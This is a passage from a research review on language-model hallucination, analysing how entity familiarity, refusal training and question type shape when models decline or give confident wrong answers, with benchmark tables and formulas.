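Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it did not prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and seven of the famous ones. The difference between the two models therefore probably comes from how their developers trained them.

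### When a model acts on the signal

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, included the middle of the popularity range, which the earlier work had left out. It tested twelve models from four families on 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish entities in ten bands of Wikipedia page views. In Bielik 11B, the familiarity score rose with page views across the whole range, with a rank correlation of 0.57. In Gemma 4 12B, the score separated real names from invented ones but barely changed with popularity, with a correlation of 0.09.

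Extra training on Polish text seems to create this gradation. PLLuM, another Polish family, includes two models that began as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Brzezinka compared each original with its Polish successor and found that the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the Llama model and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the Mistral model. Greater exposure can therefore turn recognition from a nearly yes-or-no signal into a graded one. A model with graded recognition could have a threshold somewhere in the popularity range above which it starts to answer.

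Gemma 4 12B was the only model with enough refusals to test whether recognition controls them. Steering it towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, fabricated biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often produced nonsense.

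Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about only a few famous athletes, mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores. But among obscure and invented athletes, the score barely predicted which ones it would decline to answer about. The steering also acted on every token of the answer and used a direction derived from the same athletes it was tested on. The steering results show that the familiarity signal can control refusals, but not how much it does so in normal use.

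The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time about cities. That looks more like a policy of caution about biographies than a direct response to familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measured how well models recognise names, found a similar split between models that often decline and models that always produce a confident-looking biography. On average across the models it tested, refusals fell as recognition rose.

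Declining is not the default in every model, either. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families. Just before each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for a token that begins a refusal, and worked out how much each component contributed to the difference. Components that push towards answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that push towards declining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no available answer.

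This is close to the reverse of the account of Haiku, where recognition has to overcome a readiness to decline. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing, not questions about unfamiliar names. A model that leans towards answering could still make most of its errors about moderately familiar entities if a half-known name weakened the late push to decline, but their experiments don't test whether it does.

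### Some questions invite an answer about anyone

A model may also answer a question about a completely unknown name because that type of question makes an answer easy to produce. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations (kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country).

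For each relation, the researchers tested whether one fixed formula could turn the model's internal representation of a subject, *s*, into its representation of the answer, *o*. They fitted the formula on real examples and checked it on others:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r, \qquad \Delta\cos = \text{average of } \bigl[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\bigr]$$

The cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. A high score means the formula brings the model much closer to the right answer than the subject's representation alone does. Lu and colleagues call relations with high scores linear. In their examples, a landmark's country scored 0.94, a star's constellation 0.92 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

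The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the share of questions answered with an invention rather than a refusal ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. In one invented answer, a model placed the imaginary Tedoso Hall in the United States. A follow-up check on Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, found a correlation of 0.58, so the pattern is not confined to small models.

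Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets the model produce a plausible answer for any subject, including an unseen one. Another explanation is that countries and constellations come from short lists, whereas almost any name could belong to a chief executive. The association held after controlling for simple measures of this kind, but Lu and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations, and they did not intervene in the models to test the cause.

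The mix of questions in a test can affect whether confident errors peak at moderate familiarity. If most questions ask for a country, models may answer freely even about invented names, which leaves less room for errors to rise with familiarity. If most ask for chief executives or parents, models may decline more often when a name is unseen and start guessing only once it is familiar. A test that asks different kinds of questions in different popularity bands could create or hide such a peak.

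### How fine-tuning sets the threshold

The same base model can learn to guess or to abstain depending on its fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They had the base model answer each question 12 times and used the number of wrong answers to score how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model.

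One copy of the model was trained on the correct answer to every question, including those the base model couldn't answer. It gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The last copy was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its refusals did not depend on familiarity. To teach a model when to decline, the examples of declining therefore have to be paired with questions it can't answer.

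Kang and colleagues obtained a similar result with rewards. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When the model lost 3 points for either declining or answering wrongly, answering could never score lower than declining, and the model learned to guess. With no penalty for declining, answering improved the expected score only if *p*, the probability of a correct answer, was above 0.6, and the model learned to decline unfamiliar questions.

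A threshold like this prevents errors about moderately familiar entities only if the model's estimate of *p* reflects its chance of recalling the particular fact. If the estimate mostly reflects how familiar the name is, moderately familiar names will pass the threshold too easily. Refusal training may not fix this, since *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that such training generalises poorly to errors driven by strong associations with the subject.

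Fine-tuning can also damage recall. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that as models learned new facts during fine-tuning, they began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews later work reporting that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also increases errors in long answers. This may be because training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it a general habit of answering without knowledge.

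In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and tested that explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it consistently got right and 8,000 it never got right. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. There was no such fall when the training set contained only familiar facts.

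The researchers then taught the model invented facts, some about subjects with realistic names, such as the fictional city "Bergadena", and others about random strings of characters. The subjects with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while even a million facts about random strings caused almost none. A general habit of answering should cause similar forgetting in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts about similar entities. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a compatible finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

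Kang and colleagues changed whether the model answers, while Kaplan and colleagues mainly explain why it loses facts. Interference could still increase the number of moderately familiar entities, because a city goes from well known to moderately familiar when the model forgets facts about it but still recognises its name. Neither group set out to measure whether confident errors peak at moderate familiarity, and the main experiments by Kaplan and colleagues left out facts that the model got right only some of the time.

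### What it takes for errors to rise with familiarity

Let *a* be the attempt rate in a popularity band and *r* the share of attempts that are right. Then the rate of wrong answers per question is

$$w = a(1-r)$$

From a less familiar band to a more familiar one, *w* rises only if the attempt rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate per attempt shrinks. A recognition signal that switches off refusals can raise the attempt rate that much, but it may not.

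In Bielik 11B, recognising a name does not switch off "I don't know", because the model almost always answers. In the follow-up study, correct answers rose from 6% of its answers for the least viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most viewed tenth. Wrong answers therefore fell from 94% to 32% of questions, even though its familiarity score was the most finely graded of the twelve.

Gemma 4 12B comes closer to the pattern. It answered 38% of questions about invented names and 56% of questions about real ones, and declined the rest. Any answer about an invented name is wrong, and for about 90% of the real entities it answered about, most of its answers were wrong. By a rough estimate from multiplying these figures, the model gives wrong answers to about 50% of questions about real people and places, compared with about 38% for invented ones.

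That comparison pools all ten popularity bands, so it can't show where errors are most common or whether they fall again for the best-known names. Even in the most viewed tenth, only about a quarter of the answers Gemma gave were right, so few of these Polish entities were probably familiar to it. In the earlier study, it also declined to answer slightly more often about obscure real athletes than about invented ones. The evidence supports a mechanism that could produce a peak in errors at moderate familiarity, but testing for that peak requires counting wrong answers in each band, up to highly familiar entities.

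## What models do with names they have never seen

In one test, 13 models answered between 7% and 86% of questions about invented names. Any answer about an invented entity is wrong, so a model's error rate on these questions equals the share it answers. The model that answered 7% could easily make more errors about moderately familiar entities. For the model that answered 86% to do so, it would have to give wrong answers to more than 86% of questions about moderately familiar entities, which leaves less than 14% for correct answers and refusals combined.

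### New names made of familiar parts

Real things that appeared after a model's training ended are also unseen, but researchers would have to replace them for every new model. Researchers can invent as many names as they need, without having to look up the right answers.

A believable invented name is new only as a whole, because it consists of tokens, or entire words, that occurred many times in training. Random strings of letters would avoid this problem, but few users ask about them, and a model could reject them by their appearance alone.

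Parts of an unfamiliar species name can suggest details about the species. Bang and colleagues asked a Claude model about "Koponeniella brandegeei", a made-up species, and it replied that this was a flowering plant native to Mexico. The second word honours the botanist Brandegee, who collected widely in Mexico, and appears in the names of real plants from there. The model may have taken the location from that association.

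### Accepting things that don't exist

That question came from NonExistentRefusal, a task in the HalluLens test. Bang and colleagues made up its names in two ways. For one set, they swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They kept 8,000 combinations that were missing from their source lists, a catalogue of species and a list of about 250,000 medicines.

For the other set, the researchers asked language models to invent businesses, events and product brands with familiar-sounding names. Models often recognised that names they had generated themselves were fictional. To reduce this bias, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles. They then searched the web to check that none of the 1,950 resulting names existed.

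The questions were worded as if the thing existed, as in "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Another language model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges 95% of the time. The table shows how often six of the 13 models treated the thing as real. The average weights the two sets of names equally.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events and brands | Average |
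|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% | 19% | 71% | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% | 13% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 68% | 74% | 84% | 15% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 19% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 78% | 86% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the generated ones. Familiar parts may explain some of this difference, since a real genus name indicates roughly what kind of organism to describe. The checks on the two sets of names also differed. A catalogue of species is never complete, so a few of the recombined names could belong to real organisms.

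A low rate of accepting invented names does not always mean that a model can recognize them as invented. Google's Gemma 2 models accepted no invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Llama 3.1 405B, which accepted the fewest names, also declined 57% of questions about real subjects in HalluLens's Wikipedia task.

A high acceptance rate also does not always mean confidence, because Claude models often hedged even when they treated the entity as real. The reply about the Mexican plant ended with a remark that this was all the model could "confidently provide". The rate therefore includes hedged wrong answers as well as confident errors.

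### The claim about places of middling frequency

The HalluLens paper reports contradictory findings on how often models accept invented things set in moderately familiar places. Bang and colleagues set each invented business in a real city and each invented event in a real country, then sorted these places into three groups by how often their names occur in Google's collection of digitised books. According to the main text, models accepted the fewest invented things in the middle group, but according to the appendix, they accepted the most there.

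The appendix is almost certainly right. Both passages explain why models "refuse less and hallucinate more" about places of middling frequency, which makes sense only if acceptance was highest there. The main text also reverses another comparison in the same discussion, saying that acceptance was generally higher for generated names than for recombined ones, although the results for all 13 models show the opposite.

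The explanation resembles the general argument that confident errors peak at moderate familiarity. A model may have so little information about an obscure city that it declines to answer, and so much about a famous one that it detects when a café is unfamiliar. For a moderately familiar city, it may have enough information to write a believable description of the café but not enough to detect that the café is unfamiliar.

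However, only the familiarity of the place varied, and every business and event was equally unseen. The names may also have differed in quality, because language models wrote them and could probably write more convincing ones for more familiar places. The result suggests that a half-familiar setting can make a model more likely to answer, but it does not show what happens when the entity itself is half-familiar.

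### Asking what a thing is or whether it exists

The wording of a question can change the attempt rate as much as the choice of model does. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and entities from fields such as medicine, law, science, sport and history. They made terms by replacing half the words in real ones, sometimes with blends such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". They made entities by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".

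The researchers then searched for each name in Dolma, an open collection of training text with more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared there. This removed 28% of the 109,573 candidates, so recombining real parts often produces a name already in use. In a later check of 2,260 names, a model with web search flagged 4.6% as existing, but removing those names barely changed the results.

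Jung and Gonen tested six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it treated the thing as real without enough doubt. The average hallucination rate was 16% for questions about whether the thing existed, 22% for questions about its date, 29% for its place and 33% for its meaning. Gemma 3 12B raised all these averages, and without it the rate was 10% for existence and 23% for meaning.

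Newer and larger models show the same gap. The next table gives hallucination rates for a subset of 1,200 invented entities, such as festivals, elections and accidents.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
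| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted only 5% of the entities as real when asked whether they existed, but it answered 80% of the questions about where they were. A general tendency to answer no to yes-or-no questions could explain part of this gap. Even so, the model can evidently reject an unfamiliar name when asked whether it is real, but it seldom does when the question assumes that it is.

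The choice of question affects how much higher the rate of confident errors can be for moderately familiar names than for unseen ones. On "where" questions, the rate can hardly be any higher for GPT-OSS, but it can be much higher for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 4% of these questions about unseen names.

Even among names they had never seen, models were slightly more likely to answer questions about those that looked more like real names. Jung and Gonen found that a name's hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.19 with the probability a language model gives to the name, and 0.21 with the name's similarity to the real name it came from. Both correlations are weak, but they were positive in all seven open models in this comparison. This is the direction expected if confident errors peak at moderate familiarity.

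The evidence is mixed on whether further training in a specialist field makes models accept more invented terms by making the field's vocabulary more familiar. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated in response to 76% of invented medical terms, compared with 67% for the general model. On legal terms, the rate was 90% for a legal model built on Mistral and 64% for the general model. But the rate for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, was 47%, down from 90% for the general model. How developers carry out the extra training probably matters at least as much as the vocabulary.

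Models can decline to answer and still make false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) included false statements about related things. A test that records only whether the model declined would miss these errors.

### From invented names to rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose that invented names can stand in for rare ones. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare names and 0.31 with the rate for common names. Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different spelling. With common names, they more often accepted that the entity existed but declined to give a particular detail.

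A high correlation means that the combinations of model and question with more refusals about invented names also had more refusals about rare ones. The correlation could be just as high if models refused less often about rare names than about invented ones in every combination.

The comparison also leaves out names of intermediate frequency, which probably include many moderately familiar ones. Rare names had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common names had at least 500.

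### Claiming to know invented people

PhantomBench leaves out names of people, and some models are more cautious about people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three recent commercial models on the names of 995 public figures and several kinds of control name. They asked each model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name, and told it not to guess. One kind of control was a synthetic name, unrelated to the public figure but matched by region and gender.

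Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know 19.9% of the synthetic names, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same models recognised between 93% and 99% of the public figures.

These rates are best read as upper limits on false recognition. Wang and Song excluded a control name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry linked to at least ten Wikipedia editions or related sites. An ordinary first name and surname often belong to several real people, and one of them may have appeared in a model's training text. This risk is lower for invented species and festivals.

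Sharing part of a name with a celebrity did not make false recognition more likely. Gemini's false recognition rate was 18.5% for names that shared a public figure's first name and 11.0% for those that shared a surname, both below its rate for unrelated synthetic names. The other two models' rates followed the same order. This suggests that a famous surname alone is not enough to make a model treat an invented name as known. The result doesn't rule out an effect of familiar parts in general, because all these names consist of ordinary parts.

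A model may claim to recognize a name without using the facts it associates with that name. In another part of the study, the models had to label a person's occupation using only a short text. When the text gave no clue, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the occupation from memory for 17% of the public figures. It never gave that occupation when the same text used the matching synthetic name. The other two models correctly answered that they could not tell.

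*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* tested 45 fictional entities alongside thousands of real ones and invited the models to answer "unknown". Its recognition score, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that state at least one specific, true fact about an entity beyond what the question gives. Fictional people and products scored 0.02 or less. Fictional papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets models guess details that the grader accepts.

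A refusal and an invented biography both score zero, so these low scores could come from models that often decline or from models that always answer. Ignoring this difference makes the score a good measure of recognition, but it also means the score can't show how many wrong answers users would receive.

Models did much better when they had to compare names. When asked which of two entities they recognised better, they almost never chose a fictional entity over a familiar one. As with GPT-OSS, a model that can identify a name as unfamiliar may still answer a direct question about it.

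### Errors that follow from unseen facts

Base models lack the kind of default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The birthday argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a statistical reason why they make errors about unseen facts. It assumes each question has one right answer, drawn at random from many possibilities, so a model must have memorized the answer to know it.

The bound that Kalai and colleagues prove uses the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of possible wrong answers to question *c*, then with a probability of at least 99% any training method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

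$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - O\!\left(\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}\right) - \delta$$

The second term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, it is about half a percentage point. The third term shrinks towards zero as the training data grows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely and how often those responses occur.

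Facts that appear only once in a sample indicate how many facts are missing from it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate then implies that the next statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the sample. The model can only guess those birthdays, and it will nearly always be wrong.

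Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that gets close to the lower bound by remembering every fact it has seen, so the bound does not imply that models get once-seen facts wrong. In this idealised setting, the error rate is near 100% for unseen facts and drops to zero after a single exposure, with no peak in between. The tests of forced recall showed that real models need more than one exposure to recall a fact reliably.

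The bound applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text, which would not include invented people. It is also weak when δ, the model's miscalibration, is large. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text in which people usually do answer. Later training can therefore reduce an assistant's errors below the bound for a calibrated model by teaching it to decline.

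In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the bound in simulations. They generated training data and controlled how many facts appeared only once. They then trained simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models hallucinated more when a larger share of the facts appeared only once.

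They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, as the formula allows. These experiments relate the total error rate to the make-up of the whole dataset. They do not compare facts or entities with different amounts of exposure, so they provide no direct evidence about moderately familiar ones.

The bound, combined with a recognition signal, could still help explain why models might make more confident errors about moderately familiar people than about unseen ones. If later training teaches a model to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar, it removes the errors about unfamiliar people but leaves those about familiar people when the model lacks the relevant facts.

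### Errors that follow from limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves that a model with limited memory can give high confidence to false claims even if its training data is perfect and complete. The paper treats factual memory as the task of telling a small set of true claims from a much larger set of plausible false ones when no pattern distinguishes the two.

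A simpler result shows where the errors come from. Suppose a model must accept every fact but may also wrongly accept a share ε of the false claims. Any given state of its memory then accepts a share of roughly ε of all claims. The chance that *n* randomly chosen facts all fall within that share is about ε<sup>n</sup>, so the memory needs about 1/ε<sup>n</sup> different states to handle every possible set of facts. In bits, the requirement is

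$$\text{memory per fact} \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A model with 10 bits per fact must accept at least one in every 1,024 false claims, or about 0.1%. At that rate, if there are 10,000 plausible false claims for every true one, the model accepts about ten false claims per fact. Halving that number requires one more bit per fact.

The theorem extends this reasoning from accepting and rejecting to degrees of confidence. It replaces log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the distribution of the model's confidence in facts differs from that of its confidence in false claims. The theorem shows that when memory is too small to separate the two fully, the most efficient use of it is to give some false claims high confidence, rather than to forget some facts or express doubt about them. Experiments on synthetic data showed the same behaviour.

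The singleton bound predicts wrong guesses about facts missing from the data, but a well-calibrated model would give any single guess about a birthday a low probability. The memory theorem instead predicts confident errors, including errors about claims unrelated to any entity in the training text. It therefore gives a reason to expect some confident errors about invented names even from a well-trained model.

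However, limited memory cannot be the main reason the tested models differ. If nothing else changed, a larger model should accept fewer invented things. In HalluLens, the average acceptance rate for Llama 3.1 rose from 13% at 8 billion parameters to 24% at 70 billion, then fell to 7% at 405 billion. In PhantomBench, Qwen 3 answered 33% of "where" questions about invented entities at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion, and 43% at 32 billion. Differences in how developers train models to decline to answer could easily produce such reversals.

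The memory theorem's basic setting also gives no reason to expect more errors about moderately familiar names, because it divides claims only into true and false and ignores how often a name or fact appeared. In a real model, false claims about a familiar person may be harder to distinguish from stored facts than false claims about a stranger. Confident errors would then be concentrated where the model has stored some information but not enough. Deriving this from the theorem would require an additional assumption about how models store similar facts.

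## Which popularity band gets the most wrong answers when models may decline

When a model may decline to answer, whether it gives the most wrong answers about moderately familiar entities depends on how quickly its attempt rate and its accuracy when it does answer rise with exposure.

### The condition for a peak

As before, the rate of wrong answers per question is *w* = *a*(1 − *r*), where *a* is the attempt rate and *r* is the share of attempts that are right. Suppose that both change smoothly as exposure grows, and let a prime mark the rate of change. At a peak, *w* has stopped rising and has not yet begun to fall, so its rate of change is zero:

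$$w' = a'(1-r) - a\,r' = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{a'}{a} = \frac{r'}{1-r}$$

The left side of the second equation is the percentage growth in attempts, and the right side is the percentage fall in the error rate per attempt. Wrong answers become more common when the left side is larger.

The attempt rate can't exceed 100%, so once a model answers nearly every question, any further gain in accuracy lowers *w*.

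Wrong answers equal attempts minus right answers, so they become more common from one band to the next if the attempt rate rises by more percentage points than the rate of right answers. This simpler form of the rule is easier to apply to published results.

In the invented example below, the unseen names belong to real people who don't appear in the training text, so guesses about them are occasionally right.

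| Band | Attempt rate | Accuracy of attempts | Wrong per question | Wrong per question if the model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 40% | 42% | 60% |
| Famous | 98% | 90% | 9.8% | 10% |

The middle band gets the most wrong answers when the model may decline. The model attempts seven times as many questions there as in the unseen band, while its error rate per attempt is only about a third lower (60% instead of 95%). In the famous band, it attempts 40% more questions than in the middle band, but its error rate per attempt is a sixth as high. The last column is calculated as if the model would be just as accurate on the questions it declined as on those it attempted. A real model would probably do worse on the declined questions, but the unseen band would still have the most errors in that column.

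Which band gets the most wrong answers depends on how often the model declines as well as on its knowledge. If this model answered more than 44% of questions about unseen names, with the same 5% accuracy, it would make more errors about them than about moderately familiar names. Some models answer questions about invented names far more often than that.

Greater caution can instead move the peak to famous names. Suppose a cautious model answers 1% of questions about unseen names, 20% of those about moderately familiar names with 80% accuracy, and 90% of those about famous names with 94% accuracy. It then gives wrong answers to about 1%, 4% and 5.4% of the questions, respectively.

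### Opposite trends on the same questions

Both kinds of model appear in the *Head-to-Tail* results. Sun and colleagues told 16 models, all from 2023 or earlier, to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if they did not know. The prompt included two example questions, one about the capital of China and one about the capital of a made-up country, and gave "unsure" as the answer to the second. Each question template supplied equal numbers of head, torso and tail questions, so the three bands contain the same mix of question types. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 840.

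The table gives results for four models, with attempt rates and errors per attempt calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model and band | Attempt rate | Right per question | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 63.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 53.1% | 33.4% | 19.7% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 34.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 46% |
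| ChatGPT, head | 46.6% | 29.4% | 17.2% | 37% |
| ChatGPT, torso | 36.5% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 40% |
| ChatGPT, tail | 20.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 46.5% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 46.2% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 44.7% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 86% |
| LLaMA 33B, head | 98.8% | 26.0% | 72.8% | 74% |
| LLaMA 33B, torso | 98.5% | 19.8% | 78.7% | 80% |
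| LLaMA 33B, tail | 97.4% | 8.8% | 88.6% | 91% |

As a share of all questions, including those it declined, GPT-4's wrong answers were most common for the most popular entities and least common for the least popular. Models that must answer usually show the reverse. The pattern arose because GPT-4 attempted 29 points fewer of the questions about the least popular entities than about the most popular, while its share of right answers was only 21 points lower. When it did answer, it was still least reliable about the least popular entities.

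Llama 2 70B declined more than half the questions, at nearly the same rate in every popularity band. From head to tail, its attempts fell by less than two percentage points while its right answers fell by ten, so its wrong answers rose by eight. LLaMA 33B, an older model not trained as an assistant, almost never declined. It gave many more wrong answers, and these also increased from head to tail.

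Wrong answers per question rose from head to tail in ten of the 16 models and fell in five. Only Falcon-Instruct 7B gave more wrong answers about the torso than about the head or tail, by half a point. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors depend on both what a model knows and how well it judges its own confidence. Some models judged it poorly. Vicuna 13B, for example, declined 31% of head questions but only 25% of tail questions, although it knew far less about the tail.

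### A peak in questions about films

For some subjects, most clearly films, wrong answers peak in the torso. ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 11.5% of head questions about films and the people who make them, 16.6% of torso questions and 11.8% of tail questions. With about 1,030 film questions in each band, gaps of about five points are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers reworded the questions as sentences with a blank to fill in, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 12.6%, so the torso still had the highest rate, though by a smaller margin.

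GPT-4's rates for films were 14.8%, 16.9% and 14.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Seven of the 64 combinations of 16 models and four subjects have their highest rate in the torso. They include those two, ChatGPT on books (26.3%, 29.2% and 19.2%) and Falcon-Instruct 7B on films (60.1%, 67.6% and 65.7%). In the other three, the torso leads by half a point or less.

ChatGPT's film results fit the condition for a peak in the torso. ChatGPT attempted 18% of tail questions and 63% of both torso and head questions. Its attempts grew about 3.5-fold from tail to torso, while its error rate per attempt fell only 2.5-fold, from 65% to 26%. The error rate fell again to 18% for head questions, with no rise in attempts to offset it.

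Films may show the peak because their three bands cover an unusually wide range of familiarity. The tail contains nearly all the titles, most of them obscure, while GPT-4 got more than half of both the torso and head questions right. On the academic questions, which cover papers, scholars and journals, GPT-4 got only 16% right even in the head. Its rate of wrong answers on these questions rises with popularity, from 3.7% in the tail to 6.8% in the torso and 9.9% in the head. An academic head entity may be less familiar to the model than a torso film.

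It therefore helps to sort the groups by how many questions GPT-4 got right, rather than by their labels. "General" questions come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

| Group | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, tail | 3.9% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Academic, torso | 10.5% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Films, tail | 10.9% | 14.7% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
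| Academic, head | 15.8% | 9.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Books, tail | 16.9% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| Books, head | 22.8% | 24.4% | 20.1% | 26.3% |
| Books, torso | 24.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| General, tail | 27.3% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 10.2% |
| General, torso | 36.5% | 24.1% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| General, head | 47.6% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 20.8% |
| Films, torso | 55.0% | 16.9% | 46.4% | 16.6% |
| Films, head | 59.3% | 14.8% | 51.3% | 11.5% |

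In this order, GPT-4's wrong answers rise unevenly from about 4% to 30%, then drop to around 16% in the two groups where it got more than half the questions right. ChatGPT gave the most wrong answers about books in the head and torso, where it got just over a fifth right. Both patterns resemble a peak at moderate familiarity, but they are only suggestive because the subjects involve different kinds of question and GPT-4's final drop comes entirely from films.

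### Making the same model more or less willing to answer

Sun and colleagues replaced the question about China's capital in the prompt with an example built from the same template as the question being tested. ChatGPT then answered about 16 more questions per hundred in every band, but the extra answers differed in quality.

| Band | Wrong per question, original prompt | Wrong per question, matching example | Share of extra attempts that were right |
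|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 17.2% | 24.7% | 54% |
| Torso | 14.6% | 22.8% | 49% |
| Tail | 10.5% | 20.2% | 38% |

The head still had the most errors, but the gap between it and the tail shrank from 6.7 points to 4.5. Both tests used the same model weights. When a model declines less often, its errors increase most on the entities it has learned least about. If it declines rarely enough, the tail has the most errors, as it did for the models that almost never declined.

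For very popular entities, extra attempts are more often right. The researchers asked GPT-4 for its best guess instead of "unsure" on the most popular tenth of the head questions about films. Right answers rose from 63.5% to 68.8% and wrong ones from 13.5% to 16.7%. Even then, GPT-4 declined 15% of these questions, some of which are about obscure facts, such as the year Debbi Datz-Pyle, "known for The Matrix", died.

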